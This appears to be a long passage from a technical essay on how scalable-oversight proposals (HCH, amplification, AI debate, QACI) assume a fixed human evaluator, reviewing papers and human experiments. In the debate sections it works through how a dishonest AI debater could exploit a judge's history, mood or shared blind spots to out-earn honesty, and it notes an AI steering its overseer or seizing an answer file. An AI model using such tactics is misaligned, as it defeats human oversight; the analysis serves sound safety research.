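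Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

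In these experiments, however, H was a hand-written program that used the same rules to break up every problem, so the experiments couldn't reveal any difficulty caused by a person who changes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

### What "the same H" assumes

A real Hugh's answer also depends on his state, *s*, so the full expression would be H(*s*, *q*, M), with a rule for updating *s*. HCH can leave out *s* because it makes three assumptions about the copies.

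First, every copy starts in the same state, *s*₀, which is Hugh at some particular moment, with whatever he knew and felt then. The equation relies on this when it uses the same H for every question. Iterated amplification also relies on it from one round to the next, although the real Hugh may supply data for those rounds weeks apart.

Second, a copy's state disappears when it answers, except for what it wrote. After a day on a question, a copy may have a feel for the subject or a suspicion about one of the sources, but the copy that asked receives only the answer. The copies can together do years of work without any of them getting tired, but none can build on another's experience unless the other copy writes it down.

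Third, the order of calls doesn't matter. HCH gives the same answer to a question, or the same probability of each answer, whether it is the first question or the millionth. This follows from the other two assumptions. Order can still matter within a single copy, however. Suppose Hugh consults three copies about a plan, adopts the first rating he reads, and moves halfway towards each later one. If the ratings arrive as 8, 2, 5, he ends at 5. If they arrive as 5, 2, 8, he ends at 5.75. This is consistent with HCH, because the order in which Hugh asks his questions is part of H.

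So HCH allows Hugh to be subject to anchoring and contrast, and assumes only that they affect every copy in the same way. This limits reliability amplification, a proposal Zhu describes for combining agents who are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right much more often. If five such copies make independent random errors, their majority is right 94% of the time, but a majority vote can't remove a bias that all five inherit from *s*₀.

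### Storing answers and training an imitator

A system can save work by storing each of H's answers and reusing it when the same question comes up again. This relies on all three assumptions, which are harmless for some tasks. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking into small tasks, describes a program called Affable that reuses answers in this way (Ought 2018). After one of its engineers worked through two short expressions in a simple formal language, the program could use the stored steps to evaluate every other expression automatically.

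Approval is different because Hugh's rating can depend on what he rated just before. Suppose he rates the poisoning of the dog straight after the towel theft, and the system stores his 8. Every later copy that asks about the dog gets an 8, even if Hugh would have said 6 after the shooting of the strikers. Hugh looks like a fixed evaluator only because the system never asks him the same question twice.

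Training an imitator raises a similar problem. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions. For each question they store a transcript,

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A),

which contains the original question, each subquestion with its answer, and the final answer. H′ can therefore take account of everything since Q arrived, but not of the questions H dealt with before Q. If a real Hugh were sometimes rested and sometimes tired, H′ would learn a mixture of the two, and might handle one question like the rested Hugh and the next like the tired one. The result would be close to the history-averaged approval of Section 7, except that nobody would have chosen the histories.

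The researchers update H′ throughout training because they expect the training data to change as the model that answers the subquestions improves. But a real Hugh could change too. After months of good answers, he might stop checking them, and H′ would then reproduce his carelessness in every part of the tree.

### Replacing memory with a written record

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* looks for ways to build a long piece of thinking out of short ones. H is a worker with 15 minutes, and *f*(*x*, *n*) is a procedure that solves task *x* with at most *n* calls to H. The first method that goes beyond a single worker is iteration:

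*f*(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The worker in the innermost call goes first and sees the task, the number of calls remaining (2) and an empty starting answer. This worker leaves a partial answer with notes for the next worker. The notes are the system's only memory, and they can't be longer than a worker can write or read in the time available.

The second method is recursion, in which a worker passes subquestions to other workers, who can do the same. With no limit on calls, this is HCH. In HCH the answers arrive instantly, but real workers have to wait for them. If Hugh keeps thinking while he waits, he gets more than his 15 minutes. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a different worker continue from the workspace, the written record of the task so far. The first worker's internal state is then lost, but Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if workers can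 leave notes.

The third method lets Hugh send follow-up messages. He creates a helper and gets a pointer, @1, to its current state. When he sends @1 a message, he receives a reply and a pointer, @2, to the helper's new state. @1 still points to the old state. Suppose Hugh asks @1 to rate a plan. He can then ask @2 why it gave that rating, and later return to @2 and ask whether a cheaper plan would be better. The second time, the helper remembers the plan and its rating but not the question about its reasons.

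In the notation of Section 2, a pointer stands for a state *s*, and a message produces a rating and a new state *s*′. The old state *s* stays available, so a copy's state no longer has to disappear when it answers. Ought credits this idea to Strong HCH, Christiano's extended version of HCH. Zhu describes Strong HCH somewhat differently, as copies who can talk to one another directly and share an external memory. That difference affects the third assumption. Saved states never change, so a message to one can't affect the others. With a shared memory, a copy's answer may depend on whether it reads the memory before or after another copy writes "this plan is probably a 7".

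Saved states can't be used with real workers because, in Ought's words, "Humans are not functional data structures." Changing a functional data structure creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. Nobody can save Hugh as he was at @2 and restart him from that state twice.

Ought's remedy is to treat the workspace as the worker's state. When someone sends a second message to @2, a different person reads @2's workspace and replies. The system loses whatever the first worker didn't write down, and relies on the text to put the new worker in a roughly comparable state of mind. Ought notes that letting workers edit or delete text makes a succession of workers differ more from a single worker, who would remember the earlier versions, while a successor sees only the current one. It suggests no longer trying to imitate one person taking a series of actions, and instead giving each worker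 15 minutes to make a single change to the workspace.

By Section 2's test for a sufficient state, this remedy works only if histories that produce the same workspace also give the same probabilities for all future answers. The anchored rater passes the test if it writes down its last rating. To record an influence, a person would have to know about it. Someone anchored by a hypothetical payment, like the participants in Ariely's noise experiments, is unlikely to write down that the 50¢ raised their prices.

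Losing unwritten state can be an advantage, since it also removes tiredness and irritation. But any influence that gets into the text stays in the workspace. If Hugh writes "I'm leaning towards a 7", the next worker starts with a suggested rating, which can bias them in the ways Section 4 described.

### Whether short-lived copies can build up understanding

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes as its main example a copy that knows only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then ends. Yudkowsky asks how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that draws on advanced calculus. A metaphor such as acceleration can give a beginner some idea of a second derivative, but Yudkowsky knows of none that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation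 in a design, let alone invent it.

The copies last only a day because the model must learn from many examples of a person's work, and developers couldn't collect enough if each example took a month. Yudkowsky was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano.

He accepts that the copies could follow instructions they don't understand, just as people could carry out a computer program by hand. But then their good intentions would offer little protection. A copy can refuse to help with a plan it recognises as harmful, but it can't tell whether a piece of mathematics serves a good purpose if it understands neither the mathematics nor the plan.

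Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies could carry out a harmful process, and that amplification works only if it avoids this. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he believed that people who each had little time would still eventually reach good enough answers. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

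A reader asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could use pointers to handle material too long to read. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

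Such a tree has 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 copies, whose days add up to about three million years. A copy can use the answer to one question when writing the next, so in principle more than a billion days of thought could follow one another. But each copy of Hugh starts out not knowing calculus, and he has to read what he needs from the earlier work and add something useful before the day ends.

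Zhu argues for optimism, starting with a person with an IQ of 180 who might prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic alone in 2,000 years. If each drop of 20 points makes the work take 100 times as long, a person with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. Even if those rates are right, the argument is about people who keep what they learn, so it doesn't show that text could replace their memories.

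Zhu thought that people who don't know calculus would struggle to design a rocket through HCH alone but might succeed with Strong HCH. The shared memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the people would carry out a larger process, like ants in a colony. Zhu was still unsure of the details. This may answer Yudkowsky's doubt about what the system could achieve, but it strengthens his other objection, since the people wouldn't understand what the whole system was doing.

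### Experiments with people who saw only part of a problem

Ought tested the idea with human participants and no machine learning. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, the aim was to learn whether iterated amplification, debate and related approaches could work.

In experiments Ought reported in 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A web application showed each participant one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. In one-hour sessions, the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

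These experiments didn't fully replace memory with text. Ought found that it wanted mostly the same people to return, so that they could become skilled at dividing up questions and agree on how to work together. That skill stayed in their heads, and although HCH could start with a Hugh who already had the skill, the experiments don't show that a newcomer could learn it from a workspace.

A second experiment, Relay, was closer to iteration with notes. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 volunteers worked on 40 mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The volunteers solved four puzzles.

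The low success rate is weak evidence against replacing memory with notes. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and the organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains may have stopped too early. Some players also couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and the organisers didn't rigorously compare the relays with people who worked without interruption. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on these puzzles.

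The work inside the chains is more informative. One player sometimes needed all ten minutes to read the problem and a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player made good progress when the notes contained a task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. A mistake in one line of code was still there at the end, because it was hard to understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it.

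In a third experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments about film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. (In debate, a judge usually sees the whole exchange.) The system accepted a claim only if every step looked sound.

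| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Calling every claim false would have been right about 51% of the time, so the arguments helped. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and picked the best rule for each row. With two other rules, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%. There were also only 49 arguments, and Ought says the results don't show whether the last two rows really differ.

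The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the same text didn't put different people in comparable states of mind. Copies of one person would probably disagree less, since they would share the same background and habits, but they would still lack whatever the text left out. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting the claim called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered through the review, so the expert arguing against the claim couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

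## The fixed judge in debate theory

In debate, two AI systems do most of the thinking, whereas in HCH copies of Hugh do all of it. Hugh only decides which system won the debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. The theory treats the judge as a fixed evaluator, and the item being evaluated is the transcript of a whole debate.

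### The game and its equilibrium

The two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and Hugh reads the transcript and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

In one example, the question is where Hugh should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that Hugh's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, she loses, and she would have done better to start with Bali. Irving and colleagues hope that systems trained against each other in this way will learn to be honest, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true depends on the setting, and they say it needs testing.

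To see how the equilibrium argument works, take a debate with one statement each. Write H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 if Hugh sides with Alice after question *q*, her statement *x* and Bob's reply *y*. Alice can force a win if

there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*.

Alice works backwards from Hugh's verdicts, finding Bob's best reply to each statement she might make and choosing one that wins even against that reply. Longer debates add more layers of replies. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a fast and simple judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below some huge number. She gives the total and the count for the lower half, and Bob points to the half she is lying about. They keep halving the range until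 the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

The judge in that proof is an algorithm that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. Hugh's verdict would also depend on his state *s*, so we would write it as H(*s*, *q*, *x*, *y*). Suppose he has just judged a debate in which somebody's promise of a fast official service turned out to be false. He now distrusts what Bob says about passports and sides with Alice, so Alaska becomes a winning answer even though the transcript is the same.

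This alone doesn't ruin the argument. If the debaters know Hugh's state, they can work backwards from the verdicts he would give in that state. The honest debater still wins if lies are harder to defend than to refute in every possible state, but that is a stronger condition than the original claim.

One debate can also change Hugh's state, and so how he judges the next. Irving and colleagues describe each debate as an independent game. They accept that debaters could use information from past debates, but argue that the best way to play stays the same because the game is zero-sum. Their argument holds only if past debates leave the judge unchanged. Suppose Alice normally wins half her debates. She could use a line of attack that wins only 40% of the time but leaves Hugh suspicious of Bob's kind of evidence, so that she wins the next debate 70% of the time. Over two debates she expects 1.1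 wins instead of 1. If developers reward each debate separately, she gains nothing by accepting worse odds in the first, but what she says to win it can still change how Hugh judges the next.

Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict Hugh's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. A model that sees only the transcript would be a fixed judge but, like H′ in Section 8, it would learn a mixture of Hugh's states.

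### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount, even against an opponent with no limit. The paper represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any query. In the simplest version, the same query always gets the same answer. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument. The other, Bob, points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

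A second version allows for noise. Each query *z* has a fixed probability of a yes, P(O(*z*) = 1), and each response is independent of the others. This is the noisy fixed evaluator of Section 1. One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

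The theorem for this version assumes that a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The protocol then accepts a true claim at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5 of the time. The number of human answers it needs grows with K², not directly with the length of the argument.

The proof uses independence wherever Alice, Bob or the judge estimates a probability from repeated answers. Alice does this to answer a query, Bob to decide whether to object, and the judge to settle an objection. Each time, the proof relies on the Chernoff bound, which limits how far the average of many independent answers is likely to be from the true probability. The proof also changes the oracle's probability for one query while leaving the others unchanged, which is impossible if the answer to one query affects the answer to another.

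Alice and Bob can predict human answers instead of asking for them, so only the judge's samples have to come from people. For K = 1, the printed protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question (192 × 150² × ln 100). Constants like this simplify a proof and are not a practical recommendation, but Hugh can't give even twenty independent answers to one question.

Suppose Hugh answers every time but remembers his first answer and repeats it. The share of yeses is then either 0 or 1. Alice's honest estimate of three-quarters is wrong by at least a quarter, far more than the protocol tolerates, so she loses whatever Hugh says. Bob can therefore win by objecting to any step on which reasonable people disagree. Alice would do better to overstate her confidence and claim that everybody would see the flaw, because that claim passes whenever Hugh's first answer is yes, which happens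 three times in four.

### Estimates in place of a full argument

Recursive debates save the work of writing out a whole argument by splitting a claim into subclaims and examining only one of them, but a dishonest debater can choose subclaims that nobody can check. Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime. Alice splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time.

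Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask less of Bob. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. She earns a reward in each round if Bob's next estimates bear her out. Human judgement enters only in the last round, where her reward is

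*a* × (O − *p*).

Here *p* is Bob's estimate, O is 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no, and *a* is +1 if Alice called the estimate too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

This oracle is a deterministic function of the query, so the theorem excludes even random noise. The oracle also defines the truth, because a claim is correct if it follows from the oracle's answers to the smallest questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same observation about doubly-efficient debate, and instead models a human who may carry out a check incorrectly. If Hugh's answers to the smallest questions depend on his history, the original question has no single correct answer for the theorem to be about.

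The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can answer her own subclaims and that her argument is stable, meaning that errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause an error at most ρ times as large in the conclusion. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in an earlier version's definition of stability.) With *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice then earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. Bob can limit a dishonest Alice to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly.

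Both results depend on the oracle's answer in the last round. An honest Alice relies on it to expose Bob if his estimates have been wrong throughout, and an honest Bob relies on it to match the correct answers that his estimates imitate. Suppose ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, so that honesty earns Alice 1/16, or 0.0625. In the last round the correct answer is yes and Bob estimates 0.95. But Alice can tell that Hugh, who has just accepted several much stronger claims, will say no. She calls the estimate too high and earns −1 × (0 − 0.95) = 0.95. If she can arrange this in 7% of debates, it adds about 0.067 to her average, which is more than she earns by being honest.

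Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded, which would be misleading in this case. Bob could protect himself by predicting Hugh's state too, but then both debaters would earn their rewards by studying Hugh. Stability doesn't help, because it limits how errors in Bob's estimates spread but doesn't address errors in Hugh's answers.

### Asking eleven times

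In doubly-efficient debate, the gap between 3/5 and 2/5 looks small, but repeating the protocol and taking the majority result can widen it as far as anyone likes. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If he gives 11 independent answers, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11,

which is about 92%. (C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right.) A judge who remembers his first answer and repeats it is still right only 70% of the time. In every row of this table, a single answer is right 70% of the time:

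| How the 11 answers arise | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All are independent | 92% |
| Each later answer has a 50% chance of copying the first | 73% |
| Every later answer copies the first | 70% |
| Fresh judges, each right 80% of the time on most questions but 30% of the time on a fifth of them | 81% |

Copying the first answer even half the time removes nearly all the benefit. A wrong first answer makes the others more likely to be wrong, and the majority is then right only about 9% of the time.

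Asking 11 fresh judges restores the 92% if their errors are unrelated, though it needs many more people, as Section 7 explained. Adding judges can't remove an error they all share. In the table's last row, every judge is prone to the same mistake on a fifth of the questions. On those questions, a single judge is right 30% of the time and the majority of 11 only 8%, so asking more people makes the result worse. As the number of judges grows, overall accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%.

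A dishonest debater would look for these questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Eleven verdicts from people with the same blind spot are correlated evidence.

### Experiments with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates about science fiction stories they hadn't read. One debater argued for the right answer to a question and the other for a wrong one, and both could reveal short quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They did so in 74% of 96 "consultancies", where a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of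 consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

These judges gained experience over the course of the study. The researchers recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges, collected the data over about seven months, and showed everyone the correct answer after each debate so that judges could learn from their mistakes. No one judged two questions about the same story, which stopped facts about a story from carrying over, but habits of judging still could. The judges came to rule against debaters caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to penalise lies heavily.

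Michael and colleagues analysed the debates as independent and identically distributed, though they acknowledged that this wasn't strictly true and ran further checks. The 84% pools early and late debates, so it doesn't show how much practice helped. Practice probably doesn't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because the consultancies started in June, four months after the debates, and many judges would have had more experience by then. However, the group of participants changed during the study.

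In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues did the opposite and gave each of their 507 participants only one debate, to prevent contamination between debates. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

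The improvement was statistically significant, but it is less certain that the judges ended up better than chance. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 right answers at first and 53 later. If there were 92 people, the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its range includes 50%.

Michael's judges had almost no prior opinion about the stories, could question the debaters and saw genuine quotations, so the 26-point gap between the two studies doesn't measure the value of experience. Giving the same debates to new and experienced judges would be a fairer test. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) falls between the two studies. Its judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

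Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. A weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Discussion was riskier, because in groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse groups showed the reverse. Judges who discuss a case before voting are no longer independent, even if each has seen only one debate.

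### Errors that judges share

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors, which don't average out. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to limit the damage from such errors. He models human judgement as a function that maps each question to a probability for each answer, and assumes that it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which.

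In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that rejects human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, and he may replace the rejected answers with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

The protocol depends on which questions count towards ε. Irving points out that even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. A commenter raised the related problem that very few possible questions matter to any particular debate, so Bob could use his whole allowance to reject exactly those.

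Irving's function has no input for earlier debates, so it doesn't directly cover errors that depend on them. Such errors could fit within ε and still be dangerous. Suppose Hugh is normally in a certain suspicious state in 3% of sessions, and he gets 30% of questions wrong in that state and none otherwise. His overall error rate is 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9%, which is within a limit of 1%. If a debater learns to put him in that state every time, the rate rises to 30%.

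The obvious repair, counting a question and the history before it as one item, gives Bob too much power. Any particular history is extremely rare, so a rule that rejects every answer Hugh gives after today's history would cover far less than 1% of all items. Bob could then replace every answer in today's debate, and Alice could never win. The repair would need a further limit, such as forbidding Bob's rule to single out one session.

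Irving does include one evaluator that carries nothing over from one question to the next. To keep Bob's rule consistent, the protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asks Cliff whether to reject each answer. It restores Cliff from the saved copy before every question. Developers can restore an AI system this way but not Hugh, for the reasons given in Section 8.

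## Defining approval by one frozen moment of the person

A definition of approval can refer to the answers Hugh would give if someone returned him to an earlier state, even though nobody can do this.

### One moment and many hypothetical questions

Pick a moment, say nine o'clock on a certain Tuesday, and call Hugh's state at that moment *s*₀. The time-slice definition equates approval of *x* with the answer Hugh would give, in state *s*₀, if somebody showed him *x* next:

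A₀(*x*) = A(*s*₀, *x*).

The function in Section 2 needed an update rule because each judgement changed the state. Here every question goes to Hugh in state *s*₀, so only *x* varies. This definition makes him a fixed evaluator, no matter how much he changes in real life. If the alternating rater's sign is −1 at the chosen moment, every item scores one point below its impression, and the table shrinks from 200 entries to 100.

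The real Hugh can answer only one question at nine o'clock on Tuesday, because reading it takes him out of *s*₀. If the definition covers 100 actions, at least 99 of the ratings are claims about something that never happened. Such claims are vague until we specify how the question would have reached him. If a note about poisoning a dog appeared on his desk from nowhere, for example, Hugh might be distracted by wondering who had sent it. We can reduce this vagueness by starting from a real event in which he received a question and imagining a different question in its place.

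### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, designed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) around such an event. A program sends the user a large file of random text, a gigabyte in one version. The user, who knows how the scheme works, has a day to think and then sends back their own file. The program waits for this answer before starting an AI system whose goal depends on what the user would have answered if the first file had been different.

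The gigabyte of gibberish identifies one computer, one day and one person, much as map coordinates identify a place, because nothing else in the world is likely to contain the same random text. The user's one reply to it would teach the system very little about them, but the system can learn more in other ways, such as by asking them questions.

Leake and Persson turned the scheme into mathematics at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation. Their definition uses pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. The first splits a complete description of the world at one moment into the file, *q*, and everything else, τ. The second puts the parts back together. To pose another question, *q*′, we keep τ and swap the file:

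*f*(world) = (*q*, τ), and the altered world is *g*(*q*′, τ).

Hugh's state *s*₀ is part of τ, so it stays the same for every *q*′. The definition then takes his answer from the altered world's future. Many pairs of programs could do this, and Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs that are simple and fast and that produce an altered world whose past resembles the real one's. Once the file's location is settled, the definition reduces to a noisy fixed evaluator, a function from the text of a question to a probability for each answer.

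In the formal version, the first hypothetical question is roughly "return a good scoring of actions". The answer has to be a formula that gives every action a score when evaluated, so the user doesn't have to rate actions one at a time. One could instead ask the same user "How good is action *x*?" on a separate hypothetical day for each *x*, which would give A₀(*x*) directly.

### Progress that survives only as text

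Nobody could write a formula for everything they value in one day. The user can therefore end the day by requesting another hypothetical day that begins with their notes:

*q*₂ = answer to *q*₁, *q*₃ = answer to *q*₂, and so on,

until one of the hypothetical users writes that the work is finished. Each of them starts on the same morning, in state *s*₀, with no memory of the other days. Like the copies in Section 8 that pass notes, they build on earlier work only by reading it.

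Reading time is a tighter limit than the size of the file. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 0.7 megabytes, so a full gigabyte would take almost four years of eight-hour days. The notes therefore have to direct each new reader to the small part that matters, and Leake suggests including software to help readers find it.

Long chains also make rare accidents likely. Suppose one day in 100,000 ends without a usable answer, because the user gets hit by a truck or drops a coffee cup on the keyboard. The chance that a million days in a row succeed is then

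(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00005.

Leake's remedy is to ask 1,000 slightly different versions of each question and combine the answers, ignoring any that are missing or garbled. That should deal with accidents that affect only a few answers, such as those involving trucks or coffee. But all 1,000 users start in the same state, *s*₀, so they will tend to share any mistakes that it makes likely.

### Why the interval comes before the system

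The AI system starts running only after Hugh has answered. It can't change what he was like that morning, so it gains nothing by flattering him or wearing him down later. Putting him in a generous mood might raise his later ratings from 6 to 8, but the ratings that count under A₀ would stay at 6.

Leake argues that the system would also have no incentive to bias its predictions. Its goal depends on the answer the user would actually have given, and a biased prediction wouldn't change that answer.

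The AI system could still influence the person, even though the person comes first. Commenters raised this possibility about a related proposal by Christiano in the discussion thread *Formalizing value extrapolation*. The hypothetical person may want to predict the system before choosing a goal for it, and their choice would then depend on how the system would behave. The system might then behave in whatever way leads the person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another commenter replied that the person shouldn't simulate the system at all, at least until they know how to do it safely.

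QACI depends on similar restraint. On a user's ten-thousandth hypothetical day, someone might build a dangerous AI system that then takes over the answer file. Leake accepted that this was possible and could only hope it wouldn't happen within the one day.

### One simulated person who thinks at great length

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) freezes the person only at the start. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would work it out, instead of stating the goal itself. Christiano's process starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain, in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. The simulated person thinks for as long as they like, and the AI system adopts whatever they decide.

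Running this process would take an infeasible amount of resources, but the system only has to estimate its result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and very hard to calculate.

| | Rating one item | QACI | Christiano's 2012 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person is in state *s*₀ | Before each item | At the start of each day | Once, at the very beginning |
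| Time to think | Minutes or hours | One day, repeated | Unlimited |
| What later thinking can build on | Nothing | Text | Memory and text |

A person who keeps their memories can learn calculus once and use it for the next century. But their state then reflects a very long history, much of which they choose themselves. Commenters on *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried that such a person might become mentally ill, answer out of spite, or enjoy themselves forever and never finish. Small early decisions about their surroundings could also lead to very different conclusions.

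Christiano replied that the person could create pleasant surroundings and company, but he agreed their values might change in other ways. For example, they would soon realise they were hypothetical, which might change how much they thought hypothetical people mattered. He valued the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously be terrible if an AI system pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution. In a later version he replaced the simulated person with people living in the real world under an AI system's protection, partly because people in circumstances as strange as the simulation might reach bad conclusions.

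### The mood and ignorance of one morning

The anchored rater from Section 2 gives each item a rating halfway between its impression of the item and its last rating. An item with an impression of 6 gets a 4 if the last rating before the chosen moment was 2, and a 7.5 if it was 9. An agent that acts only on ratings of 7 or higher would act in the second case but not in the first. That decision would stay the same for as long as the agent ran, whereas the effect of a bad morning on a living rater usually ends that day.

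Designers could at least choose a morning when Hugh is rested and has not yet rated anything. Leake also suggests using many randomly chosen intervals, from one user or several. If Hugh's mood makes his ratings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point, their average over 25 separate days has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. This average is a form of history-averaged approval, with the chosen mornings as its histories. It still reflects anything the mornings have in common, such as a false belief Hugh held all year.

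Missing facts are easier to deal with, because the question can include them. Hugh may not know on Tuesday that a drug is dangerous with alcohol, but the file can include that fact. Someone still has to choose which facts to include, and reading a long briefing adds to Hugh's history, so its order and anchors can affect his judgement too.

The influence of other people is harder to correct. A question in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that moral views may depend heavily on people's status games, and that some of these games may make people want to protect their views from further reflection. If Hugh was caught up in a game like that on Tuesday, *s*₀ includes a wish not to reconsider his views.

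### What can still change the answer

Hugh's state keeps changing while he considers the question. The definition still works, because each *x* leads from *s*₀ to one answer, or to one set of probabilities over answers. But order effects can still occur within an item. Suppose an item asks Hugh to rate two plans, and reading about plan A first raises his rating of plan B by one point. "Rate A, then B" and "rate B, then A" are different items, so B can have two different ratings that are both correct by definition.

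Giving each plan its own hypothetical morning avoids this, but then Hugh never sees the alternatives. If the comparing rater had seen nothing before *s*₀, it would give every plan 5.5.

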